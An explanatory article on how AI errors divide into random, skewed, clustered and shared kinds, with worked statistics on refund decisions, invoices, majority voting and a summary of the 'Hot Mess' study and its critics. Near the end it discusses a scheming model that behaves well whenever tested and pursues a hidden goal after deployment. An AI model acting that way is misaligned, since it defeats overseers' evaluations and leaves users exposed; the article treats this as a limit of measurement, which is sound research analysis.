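# Random or systematic: the structure of AI errors and how to check AI work

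## What it means for errors to be random, skewed or clustered

The structure of an AI system's errors is the pattern they form: whether they recur when the system repeats a task, which direction they lean, which cases they affect, and whether other judges make them too. An error rate, the share of cases a system gets wrong, doesn't measure any of this, so two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how easy their mistakes are to catch.

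Suppose two AI assistants each sort 1,000 refund requests for a shop into "approve" and "refuse", and each gets 100 wrong. The first gets different requests wrong each time it sorts them, sometimes approving what it should refuse and sometimes the reverse. The second wrongly approves the same 100 requests every time.

Suppose the shop runs the first assistant twice, and each request independently has a one-in-ten chance of a wrong decision on each run. The two runs will disagree on about 180 requests, and a clerk who checks those will find about 90 of the first run's 100 errors. A majority vote over three runs leaves about 28 wrong decisions, and a vote over five leaves about 9. Five runs of the second assistant produce five identical lists with the same 100 errors, so the clerk has no disagreements to check.

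Averages work the same way when the output is a number. If the first assistant's estimates of the refund due on a damaged parcel are a few dollars too high or too low, the mean of ten estimates will usually be closer to the right figure than a single estimate. But if all ten estimates are $5 too high, their mean is also $5 too high.

The effect of a second opinion is harder to predict because it depends on who gives it. A clerk who errs on other requests will catch most of the second assistant's mistakes, but one who falls for the same 100 letters will approve them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this point about doctors and language models (AI systems that produce text): a second reader reduces error only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first reader's. Of two models that are both 90% accurate, one can make the same mistakes as the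 doctors while the other catches what they miss.

Oversight here means that people, models or tests examine an AI system's output before anyone relies on it or uses it for training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes it as catching harmful behaviour before it spreads through training, evaluation and deployment. Developers feed judgments back into models during training, so a model can learn a wrong answer that somebody marked as good. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI oversight" more narrowly, to mean one language model scoring another's outputs or supplying labels for its training. A checker is anything that judges an output, whether a person, another model or a program such as a test suite. A reviewer is a human checker.

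### The basic terms

Six terms describe most of what matters about the structure of errors. The examples stay with the refund requests.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The part of a system's error that changes from one attempt at the same task to the next; the variance measures its size | The assistant approves a request on Monday and refuses the identical request on Tuesday |
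| Systematic error | The part that comes back every time the system attempts the same task | The assistant reads 4 May as 5 April on the same form at every attempt |
| Skew | A tendency of errors to lean in one direction | Of 100 wrong decisions, 90 are approvals |
| Cluster | A group of cases, sharing some feature, in which errors are much more frequent than elsewhere | The assistant gets one in three requests with handwritten receipts wrong, and one in fifty of the rest |
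| Shared error | A case that two judges, human or AI, both get wrong | The assistant and the clerk both accept a forged receipt |
| Confident error | A wrong answer given with the signs of certainty that normally accompany right ones | The assistant quotes a clause of the returns policy in support of a refund that the policy excludes |

The terms "random" and "systematic" come from the science of measurement. JCGM (2023), the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines an error as the measured value minus a reference value. Across repeated measurements, the systematic part of the error stays constant or changes predictably, while the random part changes unpredictably. An earlier edition of the vocabulary adds that the cause of a systematic error may be unknown, so people can establish that an error recurs without knowing why.

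Most AI outputs that people check are categories, so their error can't be calculated by subtracting the right answer from the output. For categories, IUPAC's international dictionary of chemistry terms defines *systematic examination error* by which wrong answers recur. In its example, the right answer is B. One set of 29 examinations yields B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times; a second set yields B 16 times, C 9 times and E 4 times. The wrong answers C and E count as systematic because they appear in both sets, while D does not because it appears in only one. A single system can evidently make both systematic and random errors on the same question.

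Errors can be systematic without being skewed, though the two are easily confused. The US National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide to surveys of what people eat, defines systematic error as having a common direction. But it also describes how people who eat a lot tend to under-report it, while people who eat little tend to over-report. Each person's error remains when the survey is repeated, though across the whole group the errors can cancel out. Similarly, if a shop's assistant wrongly approves 50 refund requests and wrongly refuses 50 others, the same ones every time, its errors are systematic but not skewed, and the shop's total spending on refunds may look normal.

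Confident errors matter because checkers use certainty as a clue to whether an answer is correct. Amoei and colleagues note that a confidently stated wrong answer reads much like a correct one. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) describes invented content as fluent and plausible enough to escape a casual reading. Checkers can find it only by comparing the output with the source document.

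### Statistical bias and prejudice

Statisticians call systematic error "bias", which can be confusing because the word also commonly means unfairness. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too heavy every time is biased only in the statistical sense.

Systematic error and prejudice can overlap when the errors affect people. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives several examples of systematic error in AI labels: scores that run higher than human scores (a skew), topics that a model consistently gets wrong (a cluster), and worse performance on certain styles of language or demographic groups. If an assistant wrongly refuses requests written in dialect, its errors are both clustered and discriminatory. But prejudice doesn't always show up in the error count. If the shop treats its clerks' past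 decisions as correct, and those clerks turned away customers from one neighbourhood, an assistant that copies them will show no errors there.

### Random with respect to what?

Calling an error random means little unless you say what varies. JCGM says the distinction between systematic and random error may depend on context, and according to an agronomy text from Iowa State University, it depends largely on what people know. For AI systems, three things can vary: the attempt, the case and the model.

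Varying the attempt means giving the same system the same task again. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the answers may differ. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option shows bias, and one that scatters its choices over the options shows variance. The paper measures inconsistency as the share of the total error that comes from variance. Averaging over attempts reduces the variance but not the bias. In classical statistics, the two terms usually describe how answers vary when the model is trained again, rather than when the same trained model repeats a task.

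Errors can also be random across cases, when a model gives identical answers at every attempt but fails on cases that nobody could have listed in advance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets a random 50 right and another a random 52. Both always repeat their answers, so their scores stay the same when the test is rerun, but would vary across new sets of 100 questions. With an even chance of drawing a question the model can answer, the score has a standard deviation of five questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model is better. Clustering is the opposite of randomness across cases. The claim that AI mistakes do not cluster is only about this kind of randomness, so it could hold for a model that repeats every one of its mistakes.

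Finally, one can give different models the same cases and see whether they miss the same ones. The measurement vocabulary makes a comparable distinction between repeats by one operator on one instrument and repeats in other laboratories with other operators and instruments. The National Cancer Institute describes a similar effect in diet surveys, where part of the error is consistent within each person but differs between people. Someone who is embarrassed about sweets may leave them out of every report, while someone else leaves out wine. A second model can catch errors that differ between models in this way, but not errors that both models share.

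An error can be random in one of these senses and systematic in another. Suppose the assistant gets request 412 wrong on all fifty attempts, although nothing visible distinguishes it from 411 or 413, and three other models get it right. The error is systematic across attempts but looks random across cases and across models. Retrying wouldn't fix it, and no rule for flagging risky requests would pick out 412, but comparing the assistant's answer with another model's would reveal the error. Now suppose the assistant gets each handwritten receipt right only two times in three, and different receipts go wrong on each run. These errors are random across attempts but clustered across cases, so it would help to take a majority vote over several runs or to review all handwritten receipts.

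Some authors sort errors by cause instead. Patterson and colleagues, who write about software that extracts facts from medical records, call errors systematic when they share one cause and a single repair, such as adding a missing word to a dictionary, can fix them all. They call errors random when they have no common cause, such as those that come from a novel misspelling. A program that misreads one odd misspelling at every attempt would be making a random error in their terms, but a systematic one in the sense used for repeated attempts. Sorting by cause also shows an advantage of the second shop assistant, because if the 100 mistakes have a single cause and someone finds it, one correction may remove them all.

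### The need for a reference answer

Repeating a task shows whether the answers change, but not which ones are wrong. Counting errors requires a reference answer, which is the answer treated as correct. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias, too, is defined only relative to such a target. For a sum, the reference is the arithmetically correct result. For a medical diagnosis it may be the verdict of a panel, and for a refund it is what the shop's policy specifies.

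Reference answers also contain mistakes, and their effect on the measured error count depends on how much they overlap with the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 yes/no decisions wrong and the answer key contains 50 mistakes. If the key is wrong only where the assistant was right, the measured count is 150 errors. The count falls to 50 if all the key's mistakes are on decisions the assistant also got wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question match and are scored as correct. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the expected count is 140, which includes 95 real errors and 45 correct decisions marked as wrong. The other 5 real errors are marked as correct.

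Accuracy is even harder to measure when nobody knows how reliable the key is. If the assistant and the key disagree on 140 requests, the errors could all be the assistant's, all be in the key, or be split between them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that one human label of unknown reliability per output is generally not enough to determine a system's accuracy without further assumptions.

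A faulty answer key also distorts the apparent structure of the errors. A wrong entry marks the same correct answer as an error on every run, so it looks like a systematic error of the model. It does this to every model that answers correctly, so it also looks like an error the models share. When several good models all "fail" the same question, there is reason to check the key first.

Sometimes there is no single right answer. Metrologists call the resulting limit definitional uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of a metal sheet whose thickness varies from point to point, so "the thickness of the sheet" is defined only to within a certain range. Deciding whether a comment is hate speech is similar, and Fang and colleagues expect human labellers to disagree on it. If six out of ten experts call a comment hateful and a model sides with the other four, it is debatable whether the model has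 made an error.

If the people who write the key can see a customer's earlier letters and the assistant cannot, some of the assistant's "errors" are decisions that nobody could have got right from the material provided. Patterson and colleagues therefore want the labellers to work from exactly the documents the system will see. Amoei and colleagues propose setting the reference standard before scoring begins. Another remedy is to collect several labels for each case and have experts settle the disputes. All of this costs money, and the result is still only an approximation.

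### Correlation between two error records

Once we have reference answers, we can mark each judge's answers right or wrong and compare two judges' records. In the ten cases below, an assistant gets five wrong, and two possible checkers, P and Q, each get four wrong when they judge the cases on their own.

| Case | Assistant | Checker P | Checker Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
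| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | right | right |
| 9 | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | right |

P and Q are equally accurate, but P catches only one of the assistant's five errors (case 5) and Q catches three (cases 3, 4 and 5). Q's two extra catches are offset by two false alarms, on cases 6 and 7.

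Q's errors are independent of the assistant's, because Q is wrong equally often when the assistant is wrong (two cases out of five) and when the assistant is right (also two out of five). P tends to be wrong on the same cases as the assistant. It is wrong on four of the five cases the assistant gets wrong and none of the five the assistant gets right.

Error correlation puts a number on the difference. If the assistant's error rate is *p*, the checker's is *q*, and *b* is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

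φ = (*b* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*))

The product *pq* is the overlap expected by chance, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or two cases in ten. Q shares two errors with the assistant, so the numerator and φ are both 0. P shares four, which gives (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.245, or about 0.82. Shi and colleagues call the numerator the excess joint error. It is positive when errors overlap more than they would by chance and negative when they overlap less. The denominator rescales it so that two identical records score 1. P cannot reach 1 because it makes fewer errors than the assistant.

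Counting how often two judges are right or wrong together doesn't show whether their errors are related. Goel and colleagues explain that this count rises with accuracy even when the errors are independent. Two independent judges will match on 82% of cases if each is right 90% of the time, and on 50% if each is right half the time. Ten cases are also far too few to estimate φ reliably. If P's mistake on case 4 had fallen on case 6 instead, φ would have dropped from 0.82 to 0.41.

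On yes/no decisions, every shared error is a false agreement, in which the assistant and the checker give the same wrong answer and nothing flags the case. With more than two possible answers, they can also be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement gives someone a reason to look. φ does not distinguish the two situations, because each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

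## Repeating a task to separate random from systematic error

Researchers can measure how much of a system's error is random and how much is systematic by running the system many times on the same task and comparing its answers with a fixed reference answer.

### Splitting the error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it four times. The bias is the average answer minus 10, and the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. If we measure the total error as the average squared distance from 10, then

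error = bias² + variance

The two parts add up exactly because each answer's distance from 10 is its distance from the average answer plus the average answer's distance from 10. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because distances above and below an average cancel.

| Four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error due to variance |
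|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | ½ |

The model that alternates between 10 and 14 has twice the error of the model that always answers 12, but half of its error is random. Averaging its four answers removes that half and gives an answer of 12. The random share of the error shows how much of it averaging could remove, but not how large the error is.

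Four runs are too few in practice. The average of a few answers depends partly on luck, so even an unbiased model will usually seem somewhat biased. If the variance is 4, the measured bias² will be too high by 1 on average with four runs, and by about 0.13 with thirty. Hägele and colleagues resampled from 100 answers per question and found that their totals stabilized at around 30 runs, though single questions may need more.

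Systematic error can sometimes be detected without a reference answer, because a model's answers can contradict each other in ways that noise can't explain. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether models' estimates for small census areas were consistent with their estimates for the larger areas that contain them. The researchers adjusted each model's averaged answers until they added up exactly, then added the run-to-run noise back in 1,000 simulations. No simulation produced contradictions as large as those in the real averaged answers. The models included the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, so some errors of current models recur on every run.

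### What to change between runs

The simplest way to repeat a task is to resend the same prompt and change only the random seed, the number that sets the model's random word choices. But a phrase in the prompt may mislead the model every time. The resulting error then looks like bias, even though it would disappear if the question were phrased differently. Rewording the prompt between runs makes this part of the error vary, so it shows up as variance instead.

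*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared five runs of one wording with one run each of five equivalent wordings. With five wordings, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded was 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points higher, and the chance that all five succeeded was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. Repeating one prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is for users who word the same request differently.

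Averaging reduces only the effects of sources of variation that differ between runs. Suppose wording and seed each contribute a variance of 4. The average of thirty runs under one wording still has a variance of about 4.13, because all thirty share the effect of that wording. Splitting the thirty runs evenly across ten wordings lowers the variance to about 0.53. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the choice of model, the scoring method and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is) also affect results. Their effects stay in the average unless the study varies them too.

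How much the prompt and resampling each contribute to the variation depends on the task. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to resampling. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions both neutrally and with an irrelevant cue, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was between repeated answers to the same framing. This doesn't contradict the finding about wordings, because adding an irrelevant cue is a narrower change than rewording the question.

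### What repetition can repair

Averaging numerical answers reduces only the random part of the error, which can be very small. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. The answers came from 15 fairly small models with freely downloadable weights, run without extended reasoning. In the median model, error that recurred each time the model answered the same question made up 91% of the error variance. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

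Letting copies of a model discuss the question didn't make them much more accurate either. After three rounds in which the copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the recurring error was practically unchanged.

For categories, the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote over repeated runs, which researchers call self-consistency. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of runs and one particular wrong answer in the rest, a nine-run majority is right about 73% of the time. If those percentages are swapped, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time with nine runs and about 85% of the time with 25. When the wrong answers vary, the right answer can win with less than half the runs. For example, if the model is right in 40% of runs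 and spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, the right answer will get the most votes given enough runs.

Most tests mix questions of both kinds, so the best number of runs may be small. Suppose a model taking a yes/no test answers half the questions correctly in 90% of runs and the other half in 40%. One run scores 65% on average, a three-run majority vote 66.2% and a nine-run vote 63.3%. Compared with a single run, the three-run vote gains more on the easy questions than it loses on the hard ones, while the nine-run vote loses more than it gains. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that observed such reversals and attributed them to a mix of easy and hard questions.

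A higher average can also hide losses on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the first model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the second's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the many losses. Both models were weak for this test, so their most common answer was often wrong. With a stronger model, it would be wrong on fewer questions.

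Stronger models also make systematic errors. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about what a video implies, while a single ordinary run scored 78.5. On the questions Gemini got wrong, two or more runs often contained the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

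Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors they make are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also cut the share of problems that the model got wrong in more than half its runs from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics problems, a vote over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

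### The "Hot Mess" study

*The Hot Mess of AI* applied the split between bias and variance to the question of whether very capable AI systems, if they fail, will consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended or behave erratically. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the sign of consistent pursuit and variance as the sign of erratic behaviour. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

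The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To examine the effect of model size, it also tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The research dates from the summer of 2025, so even the strongest models tested are several generations old.

| Task | What each run produces | How the study measured the error |
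|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), both multiple choice | One option, or a probability for each option | Distance from the right answer, as described below |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | A pass or fail on each unit test | Squared distance from passing every test |
| Questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected | One option, or a free answer | As for other multiple choice; for free answers, only how much the text varied |
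| An artificial optimisation task | A path towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Squared distance from the lowest point |

For multiple choice, each run counts as a set of probabilities over the options. If the model simply picks a letter, that letter gets practically all of the probability. The researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities over the runs and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. With *y* for the right answer, *f* for one run and *f̄* for this average, the error splits into

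error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term replaces bias² and the second replaces the variance. For a whole test, the study divides the summed variance by the summed error. Repeating the analysis with squared differences between probabilities produced the same overall patterns.

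Each question was run at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the runs generally used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three random seeds for each set, so the variance includes some of the effect of changing the prompt. On the safety questions, only the random sampling of words changed between runs.

The clearest finding is that the variance share rose with the average length of a model's reasoning about a question, for all the frontier models and tasks. On software repairs, it rose with the number of actions. Difficulty might explain this, since models reason longer about harder questions, so the paper also compares runs on the same question. When these runs were split at the median length, the longer half had a much higher variance share, although both halves were about equally accurate. The paper calls this spontaneous extra reasoning "natural overthinking".

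By contrast, deliberately giving models larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits Althoubi's finding that switching reasoning on made wrong answers more alike. It seems that more reasoning can make errors more consistent overall, while the runs in which a model happens to reason unusually long remain the erratic ones. The two studies use different measures, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their findings.

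The results on model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models, the variance share fell with size on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest, though the authors call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, and Llama 3 showed no rise. On the optimisation task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, but these networks had at most 5 million parameters and performed only that task. The paper also reports a survey in which eleven people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Those judged more intelligent by one group were judged less coherent by another. The survey is evidence about people's impressions more than about behaviour.

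The researchers collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. They note that combining runs is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which can't undo a deleted file and try again.

### The dispute over the study

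Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI systems pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. Critics objected to this conclusion more than to the measurements. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, set out several objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*.

The share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would hardly ever fail. The authors agree that the share and the amount of error are separate, and they write in their revised blog post that they care about what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They also argued that such a model would be safer than one with the reverse proportions, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to persist from run to run.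 That is reasonable if both models have the same total error, but the share still doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

The authors conceded more about the word "incoherent", which suggests a muddled reasoner or an agent that can't stick to a plan. The study measured neither. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a reply from the authors' side suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications. In the conference abstract, the authors wrote that *models* become more incoherent as they reason longer. In the revised paper, they wrote that the models' *failures* do.

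Variation isn't always a fault, either. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude both causes and asked each one 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the more recent Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is the closest thing to an update of the Hot Mess study for newer models, but it used short questions rather than the long tasks on which that study found the most variance.

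Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and found a problem with the main measure. They used the study's own code to score made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a variance share of 1.000, the maximum. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets 0.125, and one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options gets 0.940.

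This happens because averaging the logarithms puts nearly all the probability on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and every remaining slip counts as variance. Similarly, under the squared-difference measure, when a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its variance share on that question equals its accuracy, here 0.89 and 0.11. A high share is still useful for deciding how to fix errors, because a vote over repeated answers would almost always correct a model that is right eight times out of nine. But it doesn't mean the model is erratic, and the share can rise with model size simply because larger models are right more often.

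The reanalysis then used four more familiar measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. These results contradict the claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions. The authors' revised post also describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

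The finding on reasoning length is more robust. Higher accuracy can't readily explain it, since accuracy fell on the questions with longer reasoning and hardly differed between long and short runs on the same question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests instead that a long argument may be able to justify more of the options than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. The study can't rule this out. Whatever the cause, an unusually long run by these models was a sign that another run might well give a different answer.

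The inference from bias to unintended goals is much weaker. A model that always picks the same wrong option in a chemistry question probably doesn't know the answer, and the small networks in the optimisation task strayed from the path because they couldn't follow it. RobertM objects that neither kind of bias is evidence of what a system would *try* to do. The paper distinguishes failing to meet the training objective from being trained on a badly chosen one, but its authors believe their tasks contained little of the latter. Its results therefore don't show how often a model will consistently pursue a bad objective it was trained on, and the authors say this remains a problem.

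Deception is even harder to measure this way. In the paper's framework, a model that secretly works towards its own ends produces systematic error, because it keeps bringing about the same unwanted outcome. The authors gave this answer when accused of ignoring such models. However, a deceptive model might behave well whenever it is tested. The test would then record only its ordinary mistakes, which could be entirely random, and the bias would appear after deployment, so low measured bias can't rule out a hidden goal. Even a commenter who defended the paper thought a fair summary would call it "extremely weak evidence" that more capable systems will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

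The variance also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or it may never look up a fact it needed. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help with the lost instruction but not the missing fact. Either failure may occur in some runs and not others, so both can add to the same variance. Separating them requires changing what the agent sees and running the task again. The authors acknowledge that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings is still an open problem.

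## Finding which way the errors lean

Repeated runs show how much of a system's error recurs. Recurring errors can still cancel when someone adds up the results of many tasks, if some results are too high and others too low.

Suppose an AI system reads the amounts on 1,000 invoices and a company adds them up. If the errors are random and independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 euros, their variances add, so the error in the total has a variance of 1,000 × 10² = 100,000 and a standard deviation of about 316 euros. If the system instead reads every amount 2 euros too high, each error is small, but the total is 2,000 euros too high.

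Random error in a total grows with the square root of the number of invoices, while the error from a lean grows in proportion to the number. In this example, each comes to 50 euros at 25 invoices. At 10,000 invoices, the random error is about 1,000 euros and the error from the lean is 20,000. The system with the smaller typical error per invoice is the worse choice for a company's accounts only if it leans, and the typical error doesn't show whether it does.

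Errors that lean one way also distort counts. Suppose 2% of the articles in an archive mention a strike, and a model labels 95% of all articles correctly. If its mistakes are all false positives, the measured share will be 7%, more than three times the true one. Fang and colleagues warn that labelling errors can distort regression coefficients and *p*-values no matter how high the accuracy looks.

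### Recording errors with their direction

For numerical outputs, the record should include the output minus the reference answer, with its sign. The average of these signed errors estimates the lean, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. Chance alone would rarely produce an average more than about two standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation is 10 euros, checking 100 invoices gives a standard error of 1 euro, so a lean of 2 euros is only just detectable. Checking 400 invoices halves the standard error and makes the same lean clear.

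When a system sorts items into categories, the usual tool is a confusion table, which compares the true categories with the ones the system gave. In this example, a shop has checked a random sample of 400 refund decisions by hand.

| | Assistant approved | Assistant refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be approved | 212 | 12 | 224 |
| Should be refused | 36 | 140 | 176 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

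The assistant made 36 false approvals and 12 false refusals. McNemar's test checks for a lean by setting aside the 352 correct decisions and treating the 48 errors as fair coin tosses. Without a lean, we would expect 24 errors in each direction, with a standard deviation of √48 / 2, or about 3.5. The 36 false approvals are nearly three and a half standard deviations above 24. With only eight errors, the same three-to-one ratio would be weak evidence of a lean, because eight fair tosses split at least as unevenly as six to two 29% of the time.

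Errors can lean one way when counted and not lean at all when measured as rates. Suppose a shop's assistant wrongly approves 10% of the refund requests it should refuse and wrongly refuses 10% of those it should approve. If 900 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal, it will make 90 false approvals and 10 false refusals, and the shop will overpay. The shop needs the counts to see the effect on its spending, and the rates to see whether the assistant tends to favor one kind of error. If the customers changed and most requests deserved approval, the same assistant would make more false refusals than false approvals.

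With more than two categories, a chi-square test compares how often each answer appears among the errors with how often it would appear if the errors had no lean. The statistic is the sum of (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all the answers, where *O* is an answer's observed count and *E* is its expected count. *E* takes some thought to work out because it depends on how common each true category is.

Both tests assume that the errors are independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to the same question in all thirty runs, that is one piece of evidence about which way its errors lean across questions. Counting it as thirty will make almost any imbalance look significant.

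### Correcting a lean from a hand-checked sample

A small random sample can correct the total for a much larger set. Suppose the shop's 400 checked decisions came from 10,000, of which the assistant approved 62%. In the sample, false approvals outnumbered false refusals by 24, so

corrected share = 62% − (36 − 12) / 400 = 56%

The standard error of this estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 if the shop ignored the assistant and used only the 400 hand-checked decisions. Survey statisticians call the first method a difference estimator. It works well when the AI is usually right, because the sample then has to measure only the gap between the AI's answers and the correct ones.

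Correcting for a lean also adds noise. If a system's errors on 1,000 invoices have a lean of 2 euros and a random spread of 10 euros per invoice, hand-checking 100 invoices and subtracting their average error from every invoice reduces the typical error of the total from about 2,000 euros to about 950. Checking 400 reduces it to about 390. But if the system had no lean, a correction based on 100 invoices would raise the typical error from 316 euros to about 950. A lean is worth correcting only when it is large compared with the uncertainty of its estimate.

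The sample also has to represent the cases it will be used to correct. A sample of complaints, or of decisions already flagged as suspicious, will usually give the wrong lean. Last year's sample usually will too if the mix of cases has changed or the supplier has updated the model. Fang and colleagues note that commercial models may change without notice. They also want the hand-labelled cases kept out of prompt design, because a team that adjusts its prompt until the errors on those cases balance will underestimate the lean elsewhere.

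Balancing the hand-labelled set across categories, as they advise, gives a better estimate of the error rate within each category, but the set is then no longer a simple random sample. In the example with two error rates of 10%, 200 requests of each kind would yield about 20 false approvals and 20 false refusals, and the shop would see no lean. To find the lean, it would have to weight the two rates by the true mix of requests.

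Reviewers whose errors lean the same way as the assistant's will underestimate that lean. If the shop's clerks overlook half of the 36 false approvals, they will record 18, and the corrected share will be 60.5% instead of 56%. A larger sample will make the estimate more precise, but it won't remove the bias from the clerks' mistakes.

A good correction fixes the total but doesn't change any individual decision, and it may not fix subtotals. If the system reads one supplier's invoices too high and another's too low, the errors may cancel out in the total while both suppliers' accounts are wrong. A company that needs each supplier's account to be right has to check a sample of invoices from each.

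### A default answer on eye charts and mammograms

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, measured a strong lean in the errors by removing parts of a prompt one at a time. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the direction of every letter in charts of 61 Es, each turned up, down, left or right. The full prompt included a rule for working out the direction from the letter's shape and an instruction that restricted the model's reasoning before it answered. A second version left out only the rule, and a third was a minimal prompt.

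The model read 98.6% of the letters correctly with the full prompt, 74.8% with the minimal prompt and 50.1% without the rule. Without the rule, 63% of its wrong answers gave the direction as "right". Each letter has three possible wrong answers, and "right" is one of them only when the letter points another way, so "right" would have made up at most a third of the errors if they had been spread evenly. The model also tended to mistake "down" for "up".

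The model's thousands of wrong readings came from six charts, which it read 30 times each. Its accuracy was near perfect on some charts, but on others its answers collapsed towards "right". The evidence is therefore very strong that its errors lean towards "right" on these charts, but much weaker for other pictures than you might expect from the number of letters.

In a second experiment with the same model, Hu and colleagues turned 16 cropped mammograms to four orientations each and asked which way the breast pointed. Without the rule, the model got 26 of the 64 images wrong. The four directions were equally common, so without a lean, each direction should have been the wrong answer about 6.5 times. The errors again concentrated on "right", with a chi-square of 19.23. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand tests. The test somewhat overstates the evidence because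 it treats four views of one mammogram as independent, but the evidence for a lean is still strong.

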